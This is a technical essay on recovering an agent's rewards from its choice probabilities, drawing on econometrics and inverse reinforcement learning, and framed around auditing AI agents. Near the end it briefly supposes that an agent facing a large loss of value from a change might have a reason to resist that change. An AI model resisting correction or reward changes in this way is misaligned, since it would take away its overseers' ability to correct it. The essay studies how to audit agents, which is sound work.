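Their Proposition 2 has two parts. First, if the economist fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and both the first-period payoff and the second-period value of one reference action in every state, then exactly one set of payoffs for the remaining actions fits the data. Second, the data cannot help the economist choose values for those fixed quantities, because each setting has its own payoffs that explain the same choices equally well.

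The one free number per state, here in each of two periods, is the payoff of the reference action. Once that payoff is known, the other rewards follow, which is why economists commonly assume a payoff for one "anchor" action. According to the proposition, choices also do not reveal the discount factor or the shock distribution.

The assumed shock distribution matters most for rare actions. If an agent takes one of two actions 20% of the time, Gumbel shocks imply that this action's value is 1.39 lower than the other's, while normally distributed shocks with the same variance imply a gap of 1.53. These estimates differ little, but for an action with a probability of one in a million, the gaps are 13.8 and 8.6. An auditor estimating how strongly an agent is averse to a dangerous action would therefore get very different answers from the same probability, depending on the assumed distribution.

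The scale of the shocks is just as arbitrary. Doubling τ and every reward doubles all the action values and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The numbers in the table are therefore in units of τ, and an auditor who does not know τ cannot distinguish strong preferences with large shocks from weak preferences with small ones.

Magnac and Thesmar also showed that choice data determine the difference in expected value between two plans, with only the discount factor and the shock distribution fixed and no assumption about the reference action's payoff (Corollary 3). In the first plan, the agent takes some action now, takes the reference action next, and then behaves optimally. In the second, it takes the reference action both times before behaving optimally.

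For the agent in state A, let staying be the reference action. The corollary compares switching now and then staying for a period with staying for both periods. The difference is

log(0.8/0.2) + 0.9 × (log 0.5 − log 0.2) = 2.21.

Both reward functions in the table give this answer. If the states are equally valuable, the advantage comes mostly from the immediate reward for switching. If B is worth 12, the advantage comes from ending up in B. The choices determine the total advantage but not how much of it is immediate reward. If the agent ignored the future, the total would equal the difference in immediate reward, so the choices would identify that difference.

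All these results require the auditor to know whose choices the probabilities describe. An 80% switching rate in A could come from one agent, or from a log that mixes two equally common types, with rates of 95% and 65%, or 99% and 61%. A similar mixture could arise if a company ran the same model under different instructions without recording which were in use. Magnac and Thesmar analyse a population with two hidden types and conclude that, within certain limits, the behaviour of one type can be almost arbitrary.

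### Looking ahead or living in the moment

The discount factor is among the unknowns because any forward-looking agent is observationally equivalent to a myopic one, which has γ = 0 and considers only its immediate payoff. Magnac and Thesmar make this point, citing earlier work by Charles Manski.

A myopic agent's Q equals its r, so giving it the forward-looking agent's action values as rewards reproduces the behaviour exactly. In the depot, a manager who plans ahead buys an engine for 8 because a new engine will earn 11 in the next period. A manager who ignores the next period but enjoys replacing engines about 0.8 more than keeping them makes the same choices with the same probabilities. We know that the depot manager doesn't simply like expensive repairs only because the example specifies the rewards, and an observer who saw just the choices could not rule that out.

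Auditors would especially like to know whether an agent pursues long-term aims, but in a fixed environment its choice probabilities cannot show this without an assumption about the reward. A developer can supply the discount factor from the training code, which helps if the agent learned to plan as that discount factor implies. But a network trained with γ = 0.99 may still have learned to respond to immediate cues that happened to precede reward, and its choices in the training environment would not reveal the difference.

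### Deterministic policies

An agent that always takes the same action in a given state reveals even less. The log ratios of its choice probabilities are infinite, so the Hotz–Miller inversion can't be applied, and the auditor learns only that the chosen action is at least as good as the others.

Suppose an agent always switches in A and always stays in B. These choices still don't determine the values of the two states. If A has value 10 and B has value 12, the reward must be −0.8 for switching in A and 1.2 for staying in B. The reward for staying in A can be any number up to 1, and the reward for switching in B can be any number up to 3.

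A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every policy optimal, including this one. So does any positive multiple of a reward that fits. Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies, which include much more than potential shaping.

A soft agent's choices rule out many of these possibilities. With zero reward, the agent in the table would switch half the time in both states, not 80% of the time in A. If its rewards were double those in the column where both states are worth 10, with τ still 1, it would switch about 93% of the time in A and 55% in B.

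## Normalizations, and which of them are unavoidable

To get a single reward function from choice probabilities, an auditor has to fix four things that the probabilities don't determine: one number for each state (the potential h), the scale of the rewards relative to the randomness of choice, the discount factor, and the distribution of the taste shocks. Economists call fixing any one of these a normalization.

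Some normalizations are conventions, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and change only the numbers used to describe the agent. Others are claims about the agent and may be false. The scale and the average size of the shocks are conventions as long as the auditor studies one agent. The discount factor and the shape of the shock distribution are claims. Fixing the potential by adding one constant to every state's value is usually harmless, but fixing it any other way can change what the agent appears to want.

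### The anchor-action method

The most common way to fix the potential is to assume a reward for one action, called the anchor, in every state. The assumed reward is usually zero, and the anchor can differ between states. Kang explains the zero-reward version step by step, and econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, a documentation page for estimation software, extends it to any known reward r₀(s).

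Call the anchor a₀. A soft agent's choices give its action value as V(s) + log π(a₀|s), and the Bellman equation gives the same quantity as r₀(s) + γE[V(s')]. Setting the two equal gives

V(s) = r₀(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s') | s, a₀].

The auditor knows everything in this equation except V. The equation has the same form as the one for the value of a fixed policy, in this case one that always takes the anchor and collects r₀(s) − log π(a₀|s) at each step. Kang shows that substituting a guess for V into the right-hand side multiplies its error by at most γ, so repeating the step converges to the only solution. Intuitively, an agent that seldom takes an action known to give zero reward must have better options, so a lower anchor probability implies a more valuable state.

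Once V is known, the action values are Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s), and the reward is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')].

The agent that moves between A and B switches with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B, with γ = 0.9. Suppose staying is the anchor action, with a reward of zero. Staying in A leads back to A, so V(A) = −log 0.2 + 0.9V(A), which gives V(A) = 16.09. The same calculation gives V(B) = 6.93. The action value of switching in A is 16.09 + log 0.8 = 15.87, so its reward is 15.87 − 0.9 × 6.93 = 9.63. Switching in B has a reward of −8.25.

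If switching is the anchor instead, each state's equation involves the other state's value: V(A) = 0.22 + 0.9V(B) and V(B) = 0.69 + 0.9V(A). The solution is V(A) = 4.46 and V(B) = 4.71, and the rewards for staying are −1.16 in A and −0.22 in B. The table shows the results for both anchors and for a third normalization, which makes the two rewards in each state average zero.

| State and action | Staying pays 0 | Switching pays 0 | Rewards in each state average 0 |
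|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | −1.16 | −0.79 |
| A, switch | 9.63 | 0 | 0.79 |
| B, stay | 0 | −0.22 | 0.10 |
| B, switch | −8.25 | 0 | −0.10 |

In the first column, the agent gets a large reward for leaving A and a penalty for returning that cancels most of it. In the second, it gets no reward for moving and a small penalty for staying, which is larger in A. The action with the higher immediate reward in B differs between columns. In all three, leaving A has a higher immediate reward than staying there, but we can't conclude that this is true of the agent's objective either, since other rewards that fit the same choices give staying the higher reward.

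### Errors in the anchor

If the auditor has the anchor's reward wrong by the same amount in every state, every recovered reward is wrong by that amount and all comparisons between them stay correct. An error confined to some states causes much larger errors in the results. Suppose the true reward for staying is 1 in A and 0 in B. V(A) is then 26.09 instead of 16.09, because the equation counts that 1 at every step of an endless stay. The true rewards for switching would be 19.63 in A and −17.25 in B, so an error of 1 in the assumed reward produces errors of 10 and 9 in the recovered ones. As econirl warns, the wrong reward still fits the observed policy, so a good fit does not reveal the mistake.

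Sampling error grows in the same way. If we estimate from a log that the probability of staying in A is 0.22 instead of 0.20, the recovered reward for switching there falls from 9.63 to 8.65. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on such errors would be about 100 instead of 10.

Rare anchors are a problem because their probabilities are hard to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), which proposes an extended anchor method, reports that an earlier method using one fixed anchor performed worse in experiments when the anchor was rare or there were many actions.

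Solving the equation also requires transition probabilities along a path where the agent repeatedly takes the anchor action. Kang notes that a simulation used to solve it must follow that path instead of the agent's usual behaviour. For example, if the anchor action is not steering, a simulated car soon leaves the road, and a log of competent driving contains little data about what happens there.

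### Fixing an average instead of an action

An auditor can avoid singling out one action by fixing an average. This is the approach of van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The auditor chooses a reference policy ν and assumes that

Σ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), summing over the available actions,

for some known function g. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor method, and equal weights with g = 0 give the last column of the table. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that exactly one reward satisfies the condition and fits the choices.

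They also give a recipe for it, which is to treat log π(a|s) − g(s) as a reward, compute the reference policy's action values under that reward, subtract the policy's average action value in each state, and add g(s). Estimating π is a classification problem (predicting which action the agent takes), and computing the action values is ordinary policy evaluation, for which standard regression methods exist. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* applies the same recipe to continuous actions such as steering angles, where no single angle recurs often enough to be a good anchor.

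Equal weights are as arbitrary as an anchor, but g can come from data. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using a second dataset that records rewards for actions drawn from the reference policy. A hospital, for example, might have records of outcomes under standard care. For an AI agent, the developer's training logs may contain the average score earned in each kind of state, even if nobody kept the reward model.

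In the two-state example, if A and B are equally valuable, the agent earns an average of 0.50 per visit to A and 0.31 per visit to B. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 12, the averages are −0.94 and 1.41. An auditor with logs of these averages and the factor that converts the developer's scores into units of τ could tell the two explanations apart without seeing the reward for any individual action.

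Changing the normalization later doesn't require estimating the policy again, because any reward that fits the choices can be converted into the one that satisfies the new condition. An auditor with no evidence for a particular anchor can at least try several and discard the conclusions that change.

### States where the episode is over

Many tasks have absorbing states, which the agent can never leave, such as a finished game. Researchers in the two literatures seem to disagree about how useful these states are. Chen and colleagues use them to calibrate the level of their Q-network, while Magnac and Thesmar list them among common assumptions that add no identifying power.

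The disagreement disappears once we separate where an action leads from the reward it gives. Magnac and Thesmar assume that the reference action leads to a state with no further choices. This describes the transitions, which the auditor already knows, and does not determine the action's reward. Chen and colleagues also assume that an absorbing state gives zero reward forever. Its value is then zero, which fixes the potential only at that state. In a maze with one exit and 99 other squares, the potential is still undetermined at those 99 squares, and Chen and colleagues choose its values there by preferring small offsets and small rewards. Magnac and Thesmar similarly conclude that even when the values at a final date are known, the analyst needs an assumption about the reference action in every period to recover the rewards.

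An ending is much more useful if the agent can choose it in every state. The future after the ending is worth zero, so the anchor equation shrinks to

V(s) = r₀(s) − log π(end|s).

If stopping gives zero reward, a state where the agent stops 10% of the time has a value of 2.3, and one where it stops 1% of the time has a value of 4.6. The auditor doesn't need transition probabilities to compute these values, and errors no longer build up along a path.

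A value of zero for the final state assumes that the entropy bonus stops there too. If the agent kept collecting the bonus for choosing between two actions that have no effect, the final state's value would be log 2/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.9.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Machine-learning researchers often restrict the form of the reward instead of fixing an action's payoff. They usually assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action.

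An agent's behavior can show that this assumption is false. In the two-state example, if staying and switching had the same reward within each state, the agent's 80% switching rate in A would mean that B was worth 1.54 more than A, but its 50% switching rate in B would mean that they were worth the same. So no state-only reward explains this agent. If it switched only 20% of the time in B, both rates would give the same difference in value, and the reward in B would be 1.54 higher than in A. Only a constant added to the reward in both states would remain unknown.

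Even if the true reward depends only on the state, it is not always recoverable. Kang gives the exact condition: only constant potentials may have a shaping term that is the same for every action. This condition fails if, in every state, all actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, builds on the state-only assumption. It trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from those of a learning agent, while the agent learns to fool the classifier. The classifier gives each step the score

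g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

and compares it with the agent's own probability of taking that action. The hope is that g will end up as the reward and h as the potential.

When the agent has matched the expert perfectly, the classifier can do no better than chance. Kang shows that the score must then equal log π(a|s). This is the log-probability reward again, so training the two networks against each other has recovered only the choice probabilities. Recovering anything more requires a unique split of the score into g and h, which Kang proves exists, up to a constant, under four conditions.

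The true reward and g must both depend only on the state. If g may depend on the action, it can absorb any potential.

Transitions must be deterministic because the expert's log-probability depends on the average value of the next state, whereas the score uses the next state that actually occurred. With random transitions, the two may never match exactly. Later variants fix this mismatch by replacing h(s') with its average, but the split is still unique only if the actions have sufficiently varied effects on the next state.

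Chains of links must also connect every state, where two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. Otherwise h can shift by a different constant in each disconnected group. Finally, training must reach the exact equilibrium, because before then the score partly reflects incomplete adversarial training.

A language model that only writes text has deterministic transitions but does not meet the condition on links. Its state is the whole text so far, and two different texts never become the same text after one more token. The possible continuations of each text therefore form their own group, and the division between immediate reward and later value remains undetermined for each text separately.

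### Scale and shocks

Choices reveal rewards only relative to τ, so van der Laan and colleagues set τ to 1 and report rewards in those units. This is just a convention for one agent in one setting, but an auditor who compares agents this way assumes they have the same τ. If one agent avoids an action with log odds of 4 and another with log odds of 2, the first may dislike the action twice as much, or its τ may be half as large. Halving a language model's sampling temperature doubles the log ratio between any two tokens' probabilities without changing the network.

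An auditor can often find the scale. If the developer trained the agent with an entropy bonus, τ is the bonus's weight in the training code. Knowing one more reward would also determine τ. In the two-state example, with the reward for staying fixed at zero, an auditor who learned that the reward for switching in A is 19.26 in the developer's units would conclude that τ is 2. The scale also matters when the anchor's reward isn't zero, because a reward of −8 in the developer's units has to enter the equation as −8/τ.

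The mean of the shocks changes neither the agent's choices nor the reward that an auditor using an anchor recovers from those choices.

The assumed shape of the shock distribution affects how large a value difference we infer from a rarely chosen action, and it also affects whether we can identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, describe work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang on models whose rewards have a known form with a few parameters. If the shock distribution may differ from the assumed one, a set of discount factors fits the data instead of a single one. If the analyst assumes only that the distribution is continuous and that the shocks are conditionally independent, every discount factor from 0 to 1 fits.

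An entropy bonus in the training code is again the best evidence an auditor could have, because an agent fully optimized with that bonus would follow the Gumbel formula exactly.

### The discount factor

Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known, as most of this literature does, and an auditor can usually take it from the training code. The same choices imply very different rewards depending on the value of γ. With the reward for staying fixed at zero, the rewards for switching in A and B are 1.39 and 0 if γ is 0, and 2.30 and −0.92 if γ is 0.5. At 0.9 they are 9.63 and −8.25, and at 0.99 they are 92.1 and −90.7.

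Economists who want to estimate γ look for something that changes an agent's expected future rewards but not its immediate reward. Abbring and Daljord cite a study of a petrol loyalty scheme in which customers bought more often as they neared a loyalty reward. If a tank of petrol is worth the same whatever the points balance, customers must have bought more often because they were looking ahead. Formally, this assumption is an exclusion restriction, which sets the immediate rewards of two particular state-action pairs equal.

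Magnac and Thesmar had already proved that one kind of exclusion restriction identifies γ. Their restriction is that the current value is the same in two states. The current value is the difference in value between taking some action now and the reference action next, and taking the reference action both times. Equating it across the two states gives a linear equation in γ alone, which has one solution unless the coefficient on γ is zero. Abbring and Daljord object that the current value mixes present and future payoffs, so an analyst would rarely have grounds for assuming it equal in two states.

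They restrict immediate rewards instead, since economic arguments usually concern those. The equation then contains higher powers of γ and can have several solutions, though under mild conditions only finitely many lie below any chosen bound less than 1. In their example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. At 0.34 the agent gives little weight to a large difference in its future, while at 0.95 it gives a lot of weight to a small one. The discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the agent looks ahead about 1.5 steps in the first case and 20 in the second, a difference that matters to an auditor worried about long-term planning.

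Some problems do have a unique solution. For example, replacing a bus engine resets its mileage, so the value of replacement doesn't depend on how worn the old engine was, and the equation becomes linear again. The analyst still has to assume that running the bus yields the same reward at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord concede is questionable.

An exclusion restriction can also be inconsistent with the data. Suppose an auditor of the two-state agent fixes the reward for staying at zero and assumes that switching has the same reward in A as in B. The recovered rewards for switching differ by 1.39 when γ is 0, and by more for every higher γ, so no discount factor satisfies the restriction. One of the assumptions must be wrong, but the auditor can't tell which from the data. Abbring and Daljord derive their main results with the reference action's reward fixed at zero, and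 extend them to rewards known up to a constant. An auditor who estimates γ this way therefore still has to choose an anchor.

*Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schiraldi and Levy, 2020) avoids the anchor by using menus that depend on the past. Suppose an agent's earlier choices affect how often an action is available, but not the rewards of the available actions. The agent can then face the same immediate rewards with different future options, so differences in its choices reflect how much it values the future. These differences identify the discount factor, and the rewards up to one constant. The dependence must reach back at least two steps, which excludes many familiar models with simple switching costs.

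### Is an anchor a convention?

Kang describes the anchor assumption as "a normalization, not a restriction". This is correct in one sense, because the assumption rules out no behaviour. Some reward function fits any choice probabilities the agent might have, together with any payoff the auditor assigns to the anchor. The state-only assumption, by contrast, rules out the behaviour of the two-state agent.

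But the same fact means that behaviour can never provide evidence for the assumption. Abbring and Daljord, who use a zero anchor themselves, call it "not completely innocuous" because it can affect predictions about new circumstances. Schiraldi and Levy call it arbitrary and say it entails a loss of generality. According to econirl, the anchor matters because two rewards that fit the same behaviour can imply different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

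The sceptics' argument is stronger when the goal is auditing. Kang's description suits someone who can use any reward that fits, perhaps to compare policies in an unchanged environment. But an auditor usually wants to say what the agent finds rewarding, and in the two-state example the anchor alone determines whether leaving B is a sacrifice. Even the standard economic example relies on outside knowledge. Kang treats the cost of a replacement engine as part of the model's specification, and a depot can look that cost up on an invoice, so this anchor is a fact about engines and more than a normalization.

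### What could anchor an AI system

An anchor action for an AI system has to be available in every state, and the agent has to take it often enough for an auditor to measure its frequency. The auditor also needs a reason, independent of the agent's choices, to believe the payoff assumed for that action.

Many simulated environments have a null action, which is the most natural candidate for an action to assume has zero reward, although its actual reward is often nonzero. A robot rewarded for every second that it holds a cup upright earns the full reward by standing still, and an agent penalized for each time step is also penalized for waiting. An auditor could replace the assumption of zero with actual values by asking the developer to run the original reward function on the null action in each state. This would disclose much less than the whole reward function.

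Using the end of the episode as the anchor gives the simpler formula, but the reward for ending is often what the auditor wants to find out. A game may award all its points at the end. Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly score the finished response, so the token that ends it receives the reward for the whole response. Setting that token's reward to zero would assume a value for what the auditor is trying to recover. Ending works better as an anchor when it is a true exit, such as an agent handing a task back unfinished, and the developer can show that the training code gave a fixed reward for it.

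A chatbot's choices between answering and refusing reveal only the difference between the two rewards. Consider a model that refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon and 1% of requests for a recipe, and treat each exchange as a single decision. If refusing has a reward of zero, answering has a reward of −4.6 for the weapon and 4.6 for the recipe, and the model appears averse to assisting with weapons. If answering has a reward of zero, refusing has a reward of 4.6 for the weapon and −4.6 for the recipe, and the model appears to like refusing some requests for its own sake. A constant reward for refusal is implausible, because it would be strange for a reward model to score both refusals equally, even though refusal looks like an outside option, which van der Laan and colleagues note may reasonably have a reward of zero. Refusals also come in many wordings, so the auditor would have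 to add up the probabilities of all of them.

The training code is better support for an anchor than intuition about what a neutral action should be worth, but it specifies the training reward, while the anchor method needs the payoff implied by the agent's own values. The two agree only if the agent learned the anchor's consequences accurately, which it may not have done if it seldom took that action during training.

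## Predictions that can be made without knowing the reward

Many audit questions are about what an agent would do under changed conditions, such as how it would behave without access to email, or how far a penalty for a risky action would reduce that action. Economists call a prediction of this kind a counterfactual. A counterfactual is identified if every reward that fits the agent's choices gives the same answer, and an auditor can then make the prediction without choosing an anchor or any other normalization. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which counterfactuals are identified.

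### Isolating the unknown part of the reward

Their method starts with a reference action a₀, like the anchor method, but leaves its rewards unknown. Let r₀ be the list of its rewards in every state, π₀ the list of its choice probabilities, and P₀ the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes it. The anchor equation gives the state values in terms of r₀. Inserting them into the Bellman equation for any other action a gives

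rₐ = Mₐr₀ + bₐ,

where Mₐ = (I − γPₐ)(I − γP₀)⁻¹ and bₐ = log πₐ − Mₐ log π₀.

The auditor can compute Mₐ and bₐ from the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and γ. All the ambiguity is in r₀, which has one unknown number per state.

After a change in the agent's situation, its new choice probabilities satisfy an equation of the same form. Suppose the change turns each action's rewards into Hₐrₐ + gₐ, where the matrix Hₐ rescales or mixes the old rewards and gₐ adds known amounts. Substituting the old equation into the new one leaves r₀ multiplied by

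HₐMₐ − Mₐ′H₀,

where Mₐ′ is Mₐ computed with the new transition probabilities and discount factor. If this expression is zero for every action, r₀ drops out, and all the rewards that fit the old choices predict the same new ones. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the prediction depends on r₀ in every other case. The condition doesn't involve the agent's choices, so an auditor can find out whether a question has an answer before collecting any data on them.

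### Penalties, subsidies and taxes

Adding a known penalty or bonus does not change the transitions and makes every H the identity matrix, so the expression becomes Mₐ − Mₐ = 0. Potential shaping gives the same result, because two rewards that fit the agent's choices differ by a shaping term, and adding the same penalty or bonus to both does not change that difference.

Suppose the developer of the agent that moves between A and B, with γ = 0.9, adds a penalty of 1 for switching in A. One reward that fits this agent makes A and B equally valuable, and another makes B worth 2 more. Under both rewards, the agent would switch 73% of the time in A, down from 80%, and 36% in B, down from 50%. The penalty also makes A a worse place to be, which gives the agent more reason to leave A, limiting the drop there, and less reason to return from B. A myopic agent would switch 60% of the time in A and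 still 50% in B, so the auditor needs the right γ to predict the change. The auditor also has to express the penalty in units of τ.

The amount by which the reward changes must be known in advance. Suppose the developer instead halves the agent's reward for switching in A. If A and B are equally valuable, that reward is 0.777, so halving it makes switching less attractive and the rate falls to 77%. If B is worth 2 more than A, the reward is −1.023, so halving it makes switching more attractive and the rate rises to 83%.

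Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how badly this can mislead in a simulated market. In each period, a firm decides whether to be active. Entering costs 9, an active firm pays a fixed cost of 5.5, and a firm that leaves recovers a scrap value of 10. An economist who sees only the firm's choices and operating profits can't identify all three numbers, and usually sets one to zero. With the scrap value at zero, the estimated entry cost is −0.5, as if the firm were paid to enter. With the fixed cost at zero, the estimated entry cost is 113.5 and the scrap value is 120. Both sets of estimates reproduce the firm's behaviour exactly.

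The table compares their predictions for a firm outside the market when demand is low. A 10% cut in the true entry cost is worth 0.9, so the two subsidies are the same policy.

| | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry rate with no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry rate with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry rate with entry cost cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
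| Change in the firm's value from the 10% cut | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

The 10% cut acts as a tax if the entry cost is negative, and it makes repeatedly entering and leaving the market look very profitable if entry costs and scrap values are huge.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also found this problem in data on US farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study by Paul Scott had assumed that, apart from its observed returns, leaving land out of crops has a payoff of zero, however long the land has been idle. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added land resale prices as a measure of the value function, which required assuming that a field's price equals its value to the owner. They could then estimate the payoffs without Scott's assumption, and their estimates led them to reject it. An auditor who wants to test an anchor could use a value network in the same way.

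Both sets of estimates gave the same long-run elasticity of 0.57, which measures how strongly cropland responds to a lasting 10% rise in crop returns. The researchers had identified the part of the payoff that depends on returns, so raising returns meant adding a known amount to the payoff.

Their other prediction was about a fertilizer tax. Resting land for a year can restore its nutrients and save fertilizer, so they modelled the tax as a charge on replanting equal to 10% of the estimated benefit of a year's rest. Under Scott's assumption, planting after a year's rest appeared to cost about $1,860 more per acre than replanting immediately. This made the estimated benefit negative, which turned the tax into a subsidy, so the model predicted 32% more cropland. With resale prices, a year's rest saved about $110 per acre on average, and the model predicted 16% less cropland.

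A developer who proposes to "double the penalty for deception" may face the same problem as the farmland researchers. If the developer knows the existing penalty, doubling it adds a known amount. If the developer has only estimated the penalty from the agent's choices, the size and even the sign of that estimate may depend on the normalization.

An auditor can identify how an agent would behave after some changes to its rewards, even without knowing the original rewards. These changes include multiplying every reward by the same known positive factor and adding one constant to all of them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that these changes, adding known amounts to the rewards, and combinations of them are the only linear changes for which behaviour can be identified regardless of the transition probabilities.

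### Removing or adding a tool

We can also predict what the agent will do after an action is removed, if the states and the other actions' transitions stay the same. Any two rewards that fit the original choices still differ only by potential shaping on the remaining actions, so they predict the same choices. Van der Laan and colleagues extend this to actions that are removed only in some states, and show that the log-probability reward can be used in place of the true one.

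For example, suppose the two-state agent can no longer leave B. Every reward that fits its old choices implies that it would now switch from A to B 64% of the time, down from 80%. An auditor could use the same calculation to predict how an agent would behave after losing its email tool, including how it would change the steps it takes before the point where it would have used email.

Removing a tool can also remove states. Suppose an agent has a browser, and the state records whether the browser is open. If only the "open browser" action leads to the open state, removing that action removes the state without affecting where any other action leads, and the prediction is still identified. But if clicking a link in a document also opens the browser, someone has to specify what a click does once the browser is removed. In general, the prediction then depends on the unknown part of the reward.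 Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that behaviour is identified in a common special case, where the state consists of the agent's previous action and outside conditions that the agent can't influence.

The effect of adding a tool is harder to predict. The new tool's reward must be a weighted combination of existing actions' rewards, with weights that sum to 1, plus any known amount, and its transitions must be the same combination of those actions' transitions. A tool that runs one of two existing tools at random would qualify. Even knowing the new tool's reward exactly would not generally be enough, because the auditor doesn't know the level of the existing rewards to compare it with.

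### Deploying in a new environment

If only the transition probabilities change, the condition becomes Mₐ = Mₐ′, which few changes of interest satisfy. A shaping term contains the next state's expected potential under the old transitions. This term no longer cancels under the new transitions, so two rewards that were observationally equivalent can predict different behaviour.

Suppose that switching in A now leaves the agent in A. Both actions there have the same consequences, so the agent chooses between them on their immediate rewards alone. The log odds of switching are

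log(0.8/0.2) − 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)),

where the values are the ones from before the change. If A and B were equally valuable, the log odds are 1.39 and the agent still chooses to switch with probability 0.80. If B was worth 2 more, they are −0.41 and the probability is 0.40. An agent that used to put up with switching to reach B has no reason to do so once switching no longer takes it there.

The predictions for B differ even more, although nothing about B has changed. With equal values, the agent still leaves B half the time. If B was worth 2 more, the agent leaves only about 2% of the time, because it could never return.

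The old choices do not limit V(B) − V(A), so they are compatible with any switching rate in A strictly between 0 and 1. The reward that makes the states equally valuable is the log-probability reward plus 1, and under it behaviour stays the same after any change in transitions. An auditor who used this reward by default would conclude that the new environment was safe because the old one was. All these predictions assume that the agent recomputes its values after the change. An auditor who can build the changed environment can instead run the agent there and observe it.

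Anchors can hide the effect of a change in the same way. In *Identification and Linear Estimation of General Dynamic Programming Discrete Choice Models*, Chou (2016) estimated how married women's work decisions would respond if their husbands' incomes grew more slowly. With the payoff of not working set to zero in every state, the model predicted almost no effect. Without that assumption, it predicted that women with below-median work experience would be less likely to work. Chou instead assumed that a husband's education and experience affect his future income but, given his current income, not the household's current payoff. That assumption could also be wrong, but economists can debate it using what they know about households.

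An auditor who knows enough about the form of the reward can still predict how an agent will respond to some changes in transitions. In the simulated market, Kalouptsidi and colleagues also changed how demand moves between high, medium and low. All three sets of costs led to the same prediction, that entry at low demand would rise from 73% to 87%. The predictions agreed because the firm can't influence demand, the unknown costs don't vary with it, and the operating profits, which do vary with it, are known.

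An auditor may also be able to predict how a customer-service agent will act when its mix of requests changes, if the unknown part of its reward doesn't depend on the requests. Moving a coding agent from a test system to a live one is different, because the same command can now have different consequences. A change in the discount factor has to meet the same strict condition as a change in transitions, so an auditor usually can't predict how an agent would act if it started planning further ahead.

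### How much the agent stands to lose

An auditor may also want to know how much an agent would gain or lose from a change, since a large loss could give it a reason to resist. If the penalty is known, the auditor can identify the change in value as well as the behaviour. Shaping lowers the agent's value in state s by h(s) both before and after the penalty, so h(s) cancels when we subtract one value from the other.

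The same argument works for removing an action. If the two-state agent is in B when it loses the ability to leave, its value falls by 6.9τ under every reward that fits its choices. This drop includes the entropy bonus or expected taste shocks that the agent loses with its second option.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove a related result for rewards without the entropy bonus. In the original environment, with the original discount factor, the log-probability reward gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies. An auditor could therefore calculate how much expected return an agent would lose, measured by its own reward, if it had to follow a safer policy.

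The auditor may be able to predict exactly what an agent will do after a change without knowing how much value it will gain. Doubling every reward of the two-state agent, with τ unchanged, changes its switching rates in the same way under every reward function that fits. But the value of being in B rises by 4.1 if the two states were equally valuable before the doubling, and by 6.1 if B was worth 2 more.

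### Bounds on the answer

When the rewards that fit the data give different predictions, an auditor can still calculate how far apart those predictions are. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) computes the smallest and largest predictions among all the rewards that fit the choices and satisfy any further restrictions the analyst accepts. These restrictions, such as requiring that a cost isn't negative, can be much weaker than an anchor.

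Suppose we know only that every reward of the two-state agent lies between −1 and 1, in units of τ. This rules out the reward that makes B worth 2 more, because that reward gives 2.307 for switching in B. It also limits V(B) − V(A) to between −0.68 and 1.08. If switching in A then stops working, the agent would still choose it between 60% and 88% of the time. The agent would therefore keep trying to switch more often than not, though the rate could rise or fall from 80%. If the rewards could lie between −3 and 3, the interval would be 16% to 98%, which is too wide to be of much use.

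A developer who clipped training rewards to a fixed range could supply such a restriction if they knew the factor that converts those rewards into units of τ. The restriction might not hold for the implied reward of an agent with inaccurate values.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated firm similar to the one above, with a 20% cut in its entry cost. The cut makes entry cheaper and leaving less risky, because the firm can return at lower cost. In the long run, the share of time the firm spends in the market falls by 6.4 percentage points. The economists assumed that operating profits were known, that staying out paid nothing, and that entry and fixed costs were not negative. Under these assumptions, the predicted effect ranged from a fall of 12.4 points to no change.

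Adding assumptions about how profits vary with demand and how entry costs compare with profits then narrowed the range to a fall of between 3.4 and 12.4 points, which was enough to determine the direction of the effect. Under these weaker restrictions, the usual normalization of the scrap value to zero was incompatible with the firm's choices and therefore false.

Bounds can also show which assumption a published conclusion depends on. An earlier study of export subsidies had found that the highest net return came from subsidizing export revenue and the lowest from subsidizing entry costs. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues confirmed this ranking under weaker assumptions than the original study's, but only if scrap values were the same in every state. If scrap values could vary between states, entry subsidies might do better than the others.

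### Choosing for the worst case

Someone may have to act on an interval like 60% to 88%. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. Their framework can describe many tasks, including planning in an environment with new transitions, but their algorithm applies the rule only to estimating how much better one policy is than another.

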